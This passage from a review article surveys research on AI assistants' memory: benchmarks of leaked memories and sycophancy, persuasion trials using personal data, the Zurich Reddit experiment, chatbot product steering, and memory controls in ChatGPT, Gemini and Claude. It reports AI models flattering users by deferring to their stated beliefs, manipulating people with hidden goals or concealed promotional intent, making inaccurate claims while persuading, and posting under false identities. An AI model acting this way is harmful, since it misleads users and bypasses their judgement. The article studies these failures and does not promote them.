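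The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy, but the models differed widely. These are the results for nine of them:

| Model | Leaked an unrelated memory | Deferred to the user's beliefs | Missed a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 88% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 84% | 11% |
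| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50% | 97% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91% | 100% | 12% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 leaked little partly because they made little use of memory, missing more than half of the helpful records. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked about as rarely as Llama 3.3 but missed only 2% of them, so a model can learn to tell most of these cases apart. Neither a larger model nor step-by-step reasoning reliably helped.

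One common mistake was attributing the user's characteristics to someone else. For example, an assistant with a stored memory that its user worries about money might assume that a friend the user is trying to help does too.

### Why these are not everyday rates

*PersistBench* searched for cases that cause failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a set of memories and a question, three other models answered, and a judge model scored how badly their answers failed. The software then wrote variations on the cases with the worst failures and repeated the process.

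It next tested the best of these cases on three models that had played no part in the search and removed near-duplicates, which left only 251 of 875 leakage cases. People then removed the unnatural ones. A median of 53% therefore means that a typical model failed about half of a set of cases that had already made other models fail, not that half of ordinary chats go wrong.

The scoring rule also raises the figures. Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy question three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure. Llama 4 Maverick leaked in 32% of its first answers but failed 59% of the cases. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have failed 69%:

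1 − (1 − 0.32)³ = 0.69

The actual figure is lower because the model failed repeatedly on some questions and hardly ever on others. If only one answer per question counts, the median rate across the 18 models is 28% for leakage and 87% for sycophancy.

The judge was also somewhat stricter about leakage than a human reader. In a check of 52 answers, it counted 25 failures and the human counted 20.

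Still, the memories cause most of the failures. When the researchers gave several models the same questions with memories taken at random from other cases, leakage fell from 4–60%, depending on the model, to 2–20%, and sycophancy fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. The lower figures may be closer to the rates for questions unrelated to a person's stored records, though people's questions often touch on their own lives.

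### Agreeing with the user

An irrelevant remark about hiking is annoying but easy to notice. When an assistant tells a user they were right in an argument, though, the user can't easily tell whether it would have said the same to someone it had no memories of.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real users' chats in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Thirty-eight students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had blamed the poster in all ten. The researchers rewrote the posts so that any of the students could plausibly have written them, and gave them to five models. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done something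 wrong.

Without personal context, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 mini. Adding a memory profile, a model's summary of the student's chats, raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 mini. The profile made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

In the three models that the profile influenced, the full chats had much less effect than the profile, adding 12, 2 and 4 points to the agreement rate. The profile was a summary of those chats and can't contain more about a student than they do, so the extra agreement must have another cause. Jain and colleagues suspect the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile. The summary may also have made each student's view of themselves more prominent. In some models, almost any added text had an effect. Unrelated chats about facts and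 writing tasks raised the agreement rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The students also rated short explanations of American policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini wrote these explanations with and without access to the students' chats. On average, the chats did not bring the explanations significantly closer to the students' own politics. The explanations moved closer only when the model had inferred those politics correctly, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

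Better inference would fix many of the mistakes about Hannah and Martin, but it makes this problem worse, because an assistant has to work out how someone votes before it can slant its explanations to suit them.

The study was small, and all its participants were students. Its models are also old now, and only the newest, GPT-5.1, did not become significantly more agreeable when given either the chats or the profile. But *PersistBench* found that GPT-5.2 often deferred to stored beliefs, so the problem remained in a newer model.

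Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested the cause more directly. They reversed the preference in users' profiles, so that a person who had favoured one side of a question now favoured the other. After the reversal, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. A model weighing the evidence would have given much the same answer with either profile.

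Even harmless memories can make a model more likely to go along with a harmful request. Researchers have separately used persuasion trials to study whether an assistant can use what it knows about someone to change their mind.

### Options that disappear

Personal information can also narrow an answer without making any part of it false. Wang and colleagues measured this in 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Llama and Qwen.

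They combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice. For each request, they pooled everything the models had suggested to anyone, usually about 20 options, and marked those that would be useful to each user. They then calculated

recall = useful options in the answer / all options useful to that user

If ten options would suit Hannah and the answer mentions four of them, recall is 40%. Average recall across the 13 models was 81% without personal information and 40% with a profile and retrieved memories. GPT-5.4's recall fell from 87% to 35%.

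The omissions varied with characteristics such as gender, age and physical health, and Wang and colleagues report that these omissions reinforced stereotypes. For example, if Martin asked about ways to meet people, an assistant might suggest a book club but leave out a climbing wall, even though he would have enjoyed either.

The models dropped options that suited the user, and users can't ask about suggestions they never see. However, a short list can be better than a long one, and nobody asked real users whether they missed the other options. A language model also decided which options were useful, although human checkers agreed with it 84% of the time.

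The same study scored models out of 100 on how well they kept irrelevant details out of their answers. Given a profile and retrieved memories, GPT-5.4 scored 86, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22. Claude's low score is surprising because earlier Claude models leaked less than most in *PersistBench*. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues attached the profile to the user's own message, so a model could reasonably think the user wanted it to consider the profile.

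The profile, which covered ten attributes including health, finances and emotional state, caused most of the harm. With retrieved memories alone, no model scored below 84. However, the software did not have to retrieve memories for every question, so some answers may have used none. The result is still a reason for caution about written profiles like the one ChatGPT now keeps, because a profile gives the model a whole description of the person at once.

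### Sensitive events and unprompted messages

Of these tests of restraint, *PersonaMem-v3* covers the newest models. Researchers at Meta, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT published it in August 2026. They built 200 artificial users from more than a million real actions on social media, then added invented chats, calendars and sensitive events such as a divorce, a miscarriage or a job loss.

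In one task, the user asks an ordinary question and the assistant has to answer helpfully without bringing up a sensitive event from their history. When the models worked as agents that searched the user's files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77%, Claude Opus 4.8 73% and GPT-5.5 70%. When the whole history was in the prompt instead, GPT-5.5 scored 64% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 38%. The models did better on general questions that called for no personal information, scoring between 75% and 87% across all the set-ups.

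Giving a model less to read didn't always help it keep personal details out of its answers. The researchers had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each condense the history into short notes and answer from those. On the sensitive task, the share of Gemini's answers that revealed something private fell from 36.6% with the full history to 6.5% with notes. GPT-5.5 hardly changed on that task, and its score for leaving personal details out of general answers fell from 85% to 78%.

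The contents of the notes don't explain this difference. When the two models swapped notes, Gemini did better with GPT-5.5's and GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's. If GPT-5.5 had written the more indiscreet notes, the swap should have had the opposite effect. The researchers think GPT-5.5 treats whatever is in its notes as safe to use, while Gemini treats it more as background. A memory format that works with one model may therefore not work with its replacement.

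An assistant that sends messages unprompted also has to decide when to say nothing. When there was no good reason to interrupt, Claude Opus 4.8 stayed silent 89% of the time, and GPT-5.5 less than half the time. But all the models were bad at interrupting when it would have been useful. In one example, the user has a flight from JFK airport in New York but asks about a train to Newark, in New Jersey. No model handled more than 12.5% of such cases correctly. The Claude models often stayed silent even when the user needed a message, so some of their correct silences may come from a general tendency not to send messages.

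### Telling the model to be careful

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction. When Wang and colleagues told models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the profile and memories, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant details rose from 16 to 91 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 22 to 81.

The less visible effects mostly remained. GPT-5.4 mini mentioned 45% of the options useful to each user, up from 39%, but it had mentioned 87% without personal information. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 15 to 34, compared with nearly 100 without personal information.

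This is what critics of selective use feared, since Martin's epilepsy could go unmentioned and still shape the advice he gets.

On *PersistBench*, the strict instruction reduced leakage across five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but made them miss more helpful memories. The permissive one did the reverse. The researchers then used GEPA, a method in which one model reads examples of bad answers and rewrites the instruction to prevent them. The resulting instruction told the assistant to separate directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant memories, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

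GEPA's instruction gave a better balance than either extreme. On sycophancy, it also did better than an instruction that Claude Opus 4.5 had written after reading the judges' marking rules, so GEPA learned something from the examples of failure that the rules alone did not provide. However, GEPA learned from 20 cases of each kind in the same test, so its instruction may work less well on questions written in another style.

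*OP-Bench* tested five methods that are applied after memories are retrieved and before the model answers. Some remind the model to check whether a memory is relevant, and others condense the memories. The most effective methods improved the over-personalisation score by up to 20%, but they could also lower the recall score by up to 8.5%. The others left recall about the same but improved the over-personalisation score by at most 6.7%. RP-Reasoner also did little to improve answers involving a mix of relevant and irrelevant preferences.

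### Filtering and sorting the records

If a model can't ignore what is in its prompt, the software can give it fewer memories. *PersistBench* tested two ways to filter them. The first includes a memory only if its similarity in meaning to the question is above a threshold. The second has another language model choose which memories to include.

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested a milder approach on seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2. They kept every memory in the prompt but sorted the memories under headings for areas of life, such as health, employment and finance. They used the same 500 cases but a different set of models, so the change in each row is a better comparison than the starting point.

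| Method | Leaked an unrelated memory | Deferred to the user's beliefs | Missed a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold, strictest setting | 50% → 0% | 88% → 14% | 20% → 97% |
| Second model chooses | 50% → 31% | Almost no change | 19% → 27% |
| All memories, sorted under headings | 56% → 47% | 96.5% → about 95% | 23% → 21% |

The assistant in the first row looks safe because the strictest setting left it with almost no usable memory to leak or use for flattery. A looser threshold isn't much better. In a separate test by Hannoon and colleagues, a threshold of 50% reduced leakage from 56% to 24% but raised the share of cases where the assistant missed helpful memories from 23% to 71%.

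The second model did better because it could judge relevance as well as resemblance, but it still made the assistant miss more helpful memories.

Of the three, only sorting reduced leakage without losing helpful memories. It also keeps Martin's epilepsy in the prompt, under "Health", when he asks about a job driving a van.

How much leakage fell depended on the headings. A fixed list of 11 headings reduced it by 5.7 percentage points on average. Letting the sorting model add its own headings, such as "Family", worked best, reducing leakage by 8.8 points. Dividing each area into subheadings reduced it by only 4.2 points.

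The method works best when each record clearly belongs to one area. Martin's tiredness, for example, belongs under both health and work. Hannoon and colleagues found that models still carried assumptions from one area to another when a memory was ambiguous. Each case also had at most 16 memories, while a long-standing user might have hundreds.

Sorting memories under headings barely affected sycophancy, probably because the memories that prompt it are often relevant to the question. If a user believes that a particular diet cures migraines and asks about migraines, the belief will appear under "Health", next to the facts the assistant needs. The assistant has to know about the belief without treating it as evidence, which it can't learn from headings.

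### Learning from people's choices

Another approach is to train assistants on people's reactions to answers that use stored memories about them. Companies already train models with a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. If it scores answers higher just for including personal details, the assistant will learn to add them.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests this risk is real. When Skywork, an openly available reward model, was given users' memories, it chose the answer that used them in 81% of comparisons, while the users themselves chose that answer in 45%.

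The study's own scoring model, built from the participants' choices, compares an answer written with memories and one written without them on 12 features:

p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)

p is the predicted chance that the user prefers the answer with memories. Each x is the value of one feature, such as how relevant the memories are or how many more headings one answer has than the other. Each w is the weight of that feature, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability.

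Extra headings are the strongest signal. If the two answers start out level, a score one standard deviation higher for extra headings raises p to 66%. The same increase in the score for how well the evidence justifies the assumptions about the user raises p to only 58%.

The model was 73% accurate on people whose choices it had not learned from. Features about memory and features about the answer in general both contributed to this accuracy, which fell to 67.0% without the three memory features and to 62.5% with only those three. Always choosing the answer without memories would have been right 55% of the time. The model may have little room to improve, because when participants who had made a strong choice were asked again three days later, they picked the same side only 74% of the time.

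The answers came from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, the newest model in any of these tests. People preferred Opus 5's answers with memories, which may mean that newer models are getting better at this, but three models are too few to show a trend. The researchers have not yet used their scores to train an assistant.

Such training could also make assistants more agreeable. Jain and colleagues note that earlier researchers often attribute sycophancy to training models to give the answers people prefer, because people like answers that affirm them. An assistant trained with a reward model built from users' choices might learn not to mention hiking in an answer about mortgages, but also learn to tell users they were right in every argument.

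## Does knowledge of a person make an assistant better at influencing them?

In trials so far, AI has been very persuasive, but giving it information about the person has usually added little. A company could set out to change what people believe or buy, and critics fear that stored knowledge of each user would make its assistant much better at this. An assistant that flatters its users can also influence them without anyone intending it.

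### Persuasion, manipulation and helpful tailoring

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) separates two kinds. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation gets around the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers consider manipulation a harm even when it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's judgement. If it succeeds, it may also leave the person worse off.

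An assistant can use the same personal information in all these ways. Suppose Martin, whose epilepsy tablets make him tired, wants a job managing a busy team. The assistant could suggest that he ask the employer about flexible hours, which is helpful tailoring because it serves a goal he already has. It could argue openly that he should wait until the tiredness passes, which is rational persuasion. Or it could manipulate him by working out that he loses confidence late at night and recommending a coaching course then, because the seller pays for each customer.

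Persuasion, manipulation and helpful tailoring need different evidence. To find out whether personal information makes a model more persuasive, researchers have to randomly assign people to use the same model with or without that information. To show manipulation, they also have to examine how the model tried to change people's minds, such as whether it lied or hid its aim. To show helpful tailoring, they have to show that people got closer to what they originally wanted. Most persuasion trials measure only a change of opinion, which could come from good arguments or bad ones.

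The DeepMind researchers studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They told Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative techniques with some participants and gave it only a hidden goal with others. How often the model used these techniques did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so a large change in either is poor evidence of manipulation.

### Adverts matched to personality

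Much of the early concern came from experiments on personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts aimed at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as "extraverted and enthusiastic" and "reserved and quiet". The researchers asked 120 people which advert in each pair was more effective, then gave them a personality questionnaire.

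People tended to prefer the advert aimed at their own personality type. Someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the extravert's advert. The effect was 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness, with no reliable effect for agreeableness. When the researchers repeated this with 471 people, the effects for extraversion, openness and conscientiousness shrank to 0.29, 0.16 and 0.20. Telling people that an AI had tailored the adverts to personalities made no significant difference.

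But each pair contained two tailored adverts and no ordinary one, so the result shows only that extraverts prefer an advert for extraverts to one for introverts. An ordinary advert might have done just as well. Later studies in the paper used other measures, and Akbulut and colleagues report that tailored messages also affected how much people were willing to pay or donate.

An assistant would also have to infer the person's traits, because few users fill in a questionnaire for it. If its estimate of a trait predicts someone's reaction to an advert only through the trait itself, the effect shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the estimate and the trait. Peters and colleagues found correlations of 0.12 for a plain assistant and 0.44 for their secret assessor. The effect of 0.29 for extraversion would therefore fall to about 0.03 (0.29 × 0.12) for the plain assistant and about 0.13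 for the secret assessor.

### Six facts about a debating opponent

The best-known evidence that personal information helps comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after debating.

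When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds of a participant agreeing more with its side were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no facts, though the margin of error was wide (26.0% to 160.7%). Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily have been chance. Human opponents who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

The 81.2% combines the effect of debating a machine with the effect of the personal information. To isolate the information, GPT-4 has to be compared with itself:

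1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49

The six facts therefore raised the odds by about 49%. The effect is substantial, but it comes from only about 150 debates with each version of GPT-4 and only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.04, where the usual limit is 0.05).

### Political persuasion with 76,977 people

A far larger experiment found a much smaller benefit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models tried to change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

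The researchers gave models personal information in three ways. Some models received the person's starting opinion and written explanation of it in the prompt. Others were trained on conversations that included the opinion, the explanation and nine further facts, such as age and party. In the third method, a separate model used all of this information to choose the most promising of several possible replies.

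Personal information increased the change in opinion by 0.43 points on average, and no method in any of the studies added more than one point. A typical conversation changed opinions by 9.4 points, so the models would have kept about 95% of their influence without any information about the person.

Other factors mattered more than knowing about the person. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an increase of 0.30 points, so the effect of knowing about the person was about the size of the increase associated with one or two extra claims.

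When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An assistant doesn't need a profile of people to mislead them with inaccurate claims.

A later experiment helps explain why quantity matters so much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached to beat it.

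### Why the trials disagree

The two results on personal information may differ partly because of how much each model could write. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. It couldn't persuade people by listing many facts, so choosing the right argument for the person may have mattered more. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models and topics, and chance could have affected the smaller one more.

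The type of information could matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring a message to someone's age or gender won't help if that trait matters little to them, and that tailoring to personality or moral values should work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that their earlier failure to find an effect of demographic tailoring doesn't settle the question, since they had tried one model and one way of prompting it. But the models in the larger experiment had people's own reasons for their opinions, and this made them little more persuasive.

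Some studies may have credited personalisation with effects that the model would have had anyway. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion, in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. Lin and colleagues then included a group without personalisation in a fourth experiment and found no significant difference. There are also few proper comparisons. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

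Tailoring can also backfire when the information is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals tailored to the recipient raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Inferred profiles contain many mistakes, so if a system tailored its appeals to them, its losses with some people could cancel out its gains with others.

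Even accurate tailoring can put people off. Yazan and colleagues told 407 people in Britain about an invented town where experts had recommended setting money aside for problems with a flood barrier. GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Everyone got the same underlying arguments, but some participants got explanations that drew on their job, studies or hobbies.

The plain version persuaded people most. When the assistant added only personal references, people's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. Adding only a warm tone with praise and emojis had about the same effect. An assistant that used both was about as persuasive as the plain one. The version made little difference to people's decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

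The personalised assistant said "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by the person's field. That may have sounded like a sales technique, and the analogies that followed added nothing to the case about floods. An assistant that chose different arguments for different people without saying so might be more persuasive.

### Trials with memories of earlier conversations

ChatGPT may know far more than six facts about a regular user. The closest test of such knowledge is Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of relationship advice, which compared chatbots with and without memory of earlier sessions.

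Memory did not make people feel closer to the chatbot. After the last session, participants also did a task in which an AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The memory group accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation. They accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, by 0.17 standard deviations. But this was one of many additional comparisons, and the researchers didn't correct for the greater chance of a false positive.

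Memory may also encourage people to reveal more. The number of personal details in people's messages rose faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation, though this comparison was also uncorrected. The memory group didn't rate their conversations as any more intimate. If the difference in personal details is real, an assistant with memory could collect material for further inferences without its users noticing that they were telling it more.

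The trial can't show whether memory makes an assistant better at persuasion, because the chatbot wasn't trying to sell anything or change anyone's politics. The researchers also told it to use what people had said without speculating further, so it wasn't supposed to act on inferred traits.

Developers can build memory specifically for persuasion. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for persuading the same user in conversations spread over several years. It records what they discussed, how trusting and receptive the user currently is, which strategies have worked, and what concessions came up in negotiation. Such a record is closer to what critics fear than a list of demographic facts is, because it tracks what works on one particular person.

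### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested inferred profiles on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used their accounts to reply to 1,061 posts with arguments written by AI.

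According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a language model built each profile by reading the last 100 posts and comments by the person who had started the discussion and guessing their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Other models used these guesses to write 16 possible replies, and an AI judge chose between them in a knockout tournament. Generic replies went through the same process without a profile. A third set of replies came from a model trained on arguments that had earned deltas.

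After the researchers excluded posts that had since been deleted, 478 remained. Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8%, replies from the specially trained model 9.0%, and human replies 2.7%.

The gap of 1.2 percentage points between personalised and generic replies could easily be due to chance. If the three groups were about the same size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points in favour of personalisation to 7 points against it. The draft also doesn't report how many of the inferred profiles were correct.

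*What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) overstates this result. It says personalisation "substantially improved" the models' persuasiveness, and notes that personalised replies were up to six times as persuasive as human ones. But the generic replies also beat the human ones by about six to one, so the profiles can't explain that advantage.

The accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Replies written under these false identities were manipulative under the DeepMind definition, whether or not they used a profile, because readers were judging the arguments partly on a false account of the writer's experience.

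The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but said the question was important and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unworkable. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members.

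The university's ethics committee approved the study. When the moderators complained, the university said it had formally warned the lead researcher but would not block publication, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. As criticism grew, the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers carried out the study (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action.

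### Selling things in a conversation

An assistant can steer purchases without knowing much about the buyer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers promoted a randomly chosen fifth of the books in different ways. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

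They also asked participants which books the system had seemed to favour. The last column shows the average share of their answers that were correct, with participants who noticed no bias counted as zero.

| How the system promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page puts them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
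| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a promoted book 20% of the time. The labels did not significantly change what people chose, which suggests that rules relying on disclosure may not work well.

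It isn't clear that the persuasion left people with worse books. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had tried to persuade kept theirs about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, but most people still kept theirs.

The experiment shows that a company could profit from steering people without a personal profile of them. It doesn't show that a profile would sell more books, because it varied how hard the chatbot pushed but not what it knew about the buyer.

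Salvi and colleagues note that major companies are now experimenting with sponsored content in AI products, after earlier calling adverts in chat a "last resort". Adverts based on a conversation's topic, like those OpenAI has introduced, don't require an inferred profile. If Hannah asks about renting a flat in Bristol, an advert for a removal firm needs only her question, and she can easily tell why it appeared. An advert for a dating service, shown weeks later because her profile records that she has moved and cooks for one, would depend on an inference that could be wrong, and she would find it much harder to work out why she was seeing it.

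### Moods, weak moments and companion apps

The most troubling uses of a profile involve timing. A shopping assistant could infer from someone's late-night messages that they were feeling low, and suggest an expensive treat before they had a night to think it over. It could notice a break-up and offer a loan for a new flat while the person was still in a hurry to leave.

A companion app, which people use for conversation and comfort, would have more intimate information about them and a reason to keep them talking. Suppose a user tells the app that she has joined a choir and will be busy on Thursdays. The app could encourage her, or it could remind her just before rehearsal how anxious new people make her. That reminder would be manipulative even if it were accurate, because it would use her anxiety to keep her on the app.

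Models have some of the abilities needed to use a person's mood to influence them. They can roughly estimate people's anxiety and low mood from short daily diaries, and they can steer people towards products. But that doesn't show that a model will influence someone more by acting on their mood. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality in conversations about giving to charity. This changed people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change whether they donated.

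Some evidence suggests that memory changes how people see an AI companion. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that people whose AI could draw on their earlier chats were more likely to regard it as a friend than as a tool. The AI's access to those chats had no effect on how appealing they found it, or on their social and emotional health.

An AI companion might do more harm by agreeing with people than by changing their minds. Most persuasion trials would miss this, because they measure whether a model can move people away from what they already think. Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile made some models much more likely to take a user's side in a conflict. Akbulut and colleagues cite separate experiments in which flattering advice made people less inclined to be considerate towards the other person in a conflict, and longer exposure to flattering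 AI left people less satisfied with human company. Together, these findings suggest that memory could deepen dependence on AI, although none of the experiments tested the whole sequence from memory to dependence.

### The Raine lawsuit

At least one lawsuit, brought against OpenAI after Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, alleges that ChatGPT's memory was among the features that contributed to his death. According to Ireri, the complaint alleges that the memory feature, which was on by default, "stockpiled intimate personal details" about him. It also alleges that the system used information about his personality, values, beliefs and preferences to build a psychological profile that kept him engaged.

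These are allegations, not findings by a court. Ireri herself cautions that it is hard to establish a definite causal link between memory and harm.

To support the claim about memory, it would help to know what ChatGPT had stored about him and which of those records were in the prompt during the relevant conversations. Experts could then run the same messages through the same model with the records removed. If the answers were much the same, the fault would probably lie in the model's behaviour more generally. If the answers were noticeably safer, the claim would be stronger, though even that couldn't show what he would have done had he received them.

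Switching memory off wouldn't necessarily make an assistant safer for someone in his position. A record that a user talked about suicide last week could help the assistant recognise the danger in a message that looks harmless by itself.

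## Can people see, correct and refuse what is inferred?

People who keep memory on need to be able to see and change what an assistant has recorded about them. By late 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all had pages where users could read what the assistant remembered, edit it and turn memory off. These controls work fairly well for facts, such as an old address. Inferences are harder to remove, because the user may never see them and the assistant may draw them again from the same chats.

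### The controls in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

Google released Gemini's Memory summary page in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that the page sorts personal details under headings such as work and relationships, and keeps a history of changes. Officially, the page is only for American adults with a paid plan, though Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the United States.

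The table compares the main controls. It draws on OpenAI help pages, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and Ellis's (2026) user guide, *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*.

| What the user wants to do | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read what it remembers | A summary that may omit details | A summary sorted by category | A list of topics, each with its full text |
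| Correct it | Highlight a passage or type a correction | Edit the summary or type a request | Edit a topic or tell Claude in a chat |
| Keep a subject out | "Don't mention this again", which deletes nothing | Delete the chats about it, or use a temporary chat | Sensitive subjects stay out unless the user opts in |
| Delete everything | "Delete and turn off memory", then delete the chats | Turn off Memory and activity saving, and delete the chats | "Reset memory", then delete the chats |
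| Have a private chat | A temporary chat, with or without existing memories | A temporary chat, which Google keeps for 72 hours | An incognito chat, which Anthropic keeps for at least 30 days |

"Don't mention this again" works for a user who is tired of hearing about an ex, but it doesn't help someone like Martin, whose epilepsy could still affect the career advice ChatGPT gives him even if ChatGPT never mentioned it.

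Some controls stop an assistant from using memories in a chat but not from collecting new ones from it. Google says that if a user turns off personalisation for one Gemini chat, Gemini can still save that chat and use it to personalise other chats. Claude has a switch for individual chats that stops it from using memories or saving new ones, but Claude may still find the chat when it searches past conversations.

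If someone turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from any chats still in their history. Claude doesn't build memories from conversations held while memory was paused. Turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't stop every use of a person's history, because it can still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, though that exception may be sensible.

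The companies differ most over sensitive subjects. When Gemini's memory is on, it may use sensitive information from the user's chats. Claude saves nothing about subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user opts in, and then shows a notice each time it saves something. If the user later opts out, Claude removes those memories. This default can also make Claude less helpful. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude will remember when suggesting recipes only if the user has opted in.

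The rule also depends on Claude recognising that a memory is sensitive. "Has epilepsy" is plainly about health, but the same remark might instead be stored as "Prefers less demanding jobs", which doesn't mention health.

### What a summary leaves out

ChatGPT's memory summary summarises a profile that background synthesis produced from the original chats, not the chats themselves. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or taken from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. It doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable.

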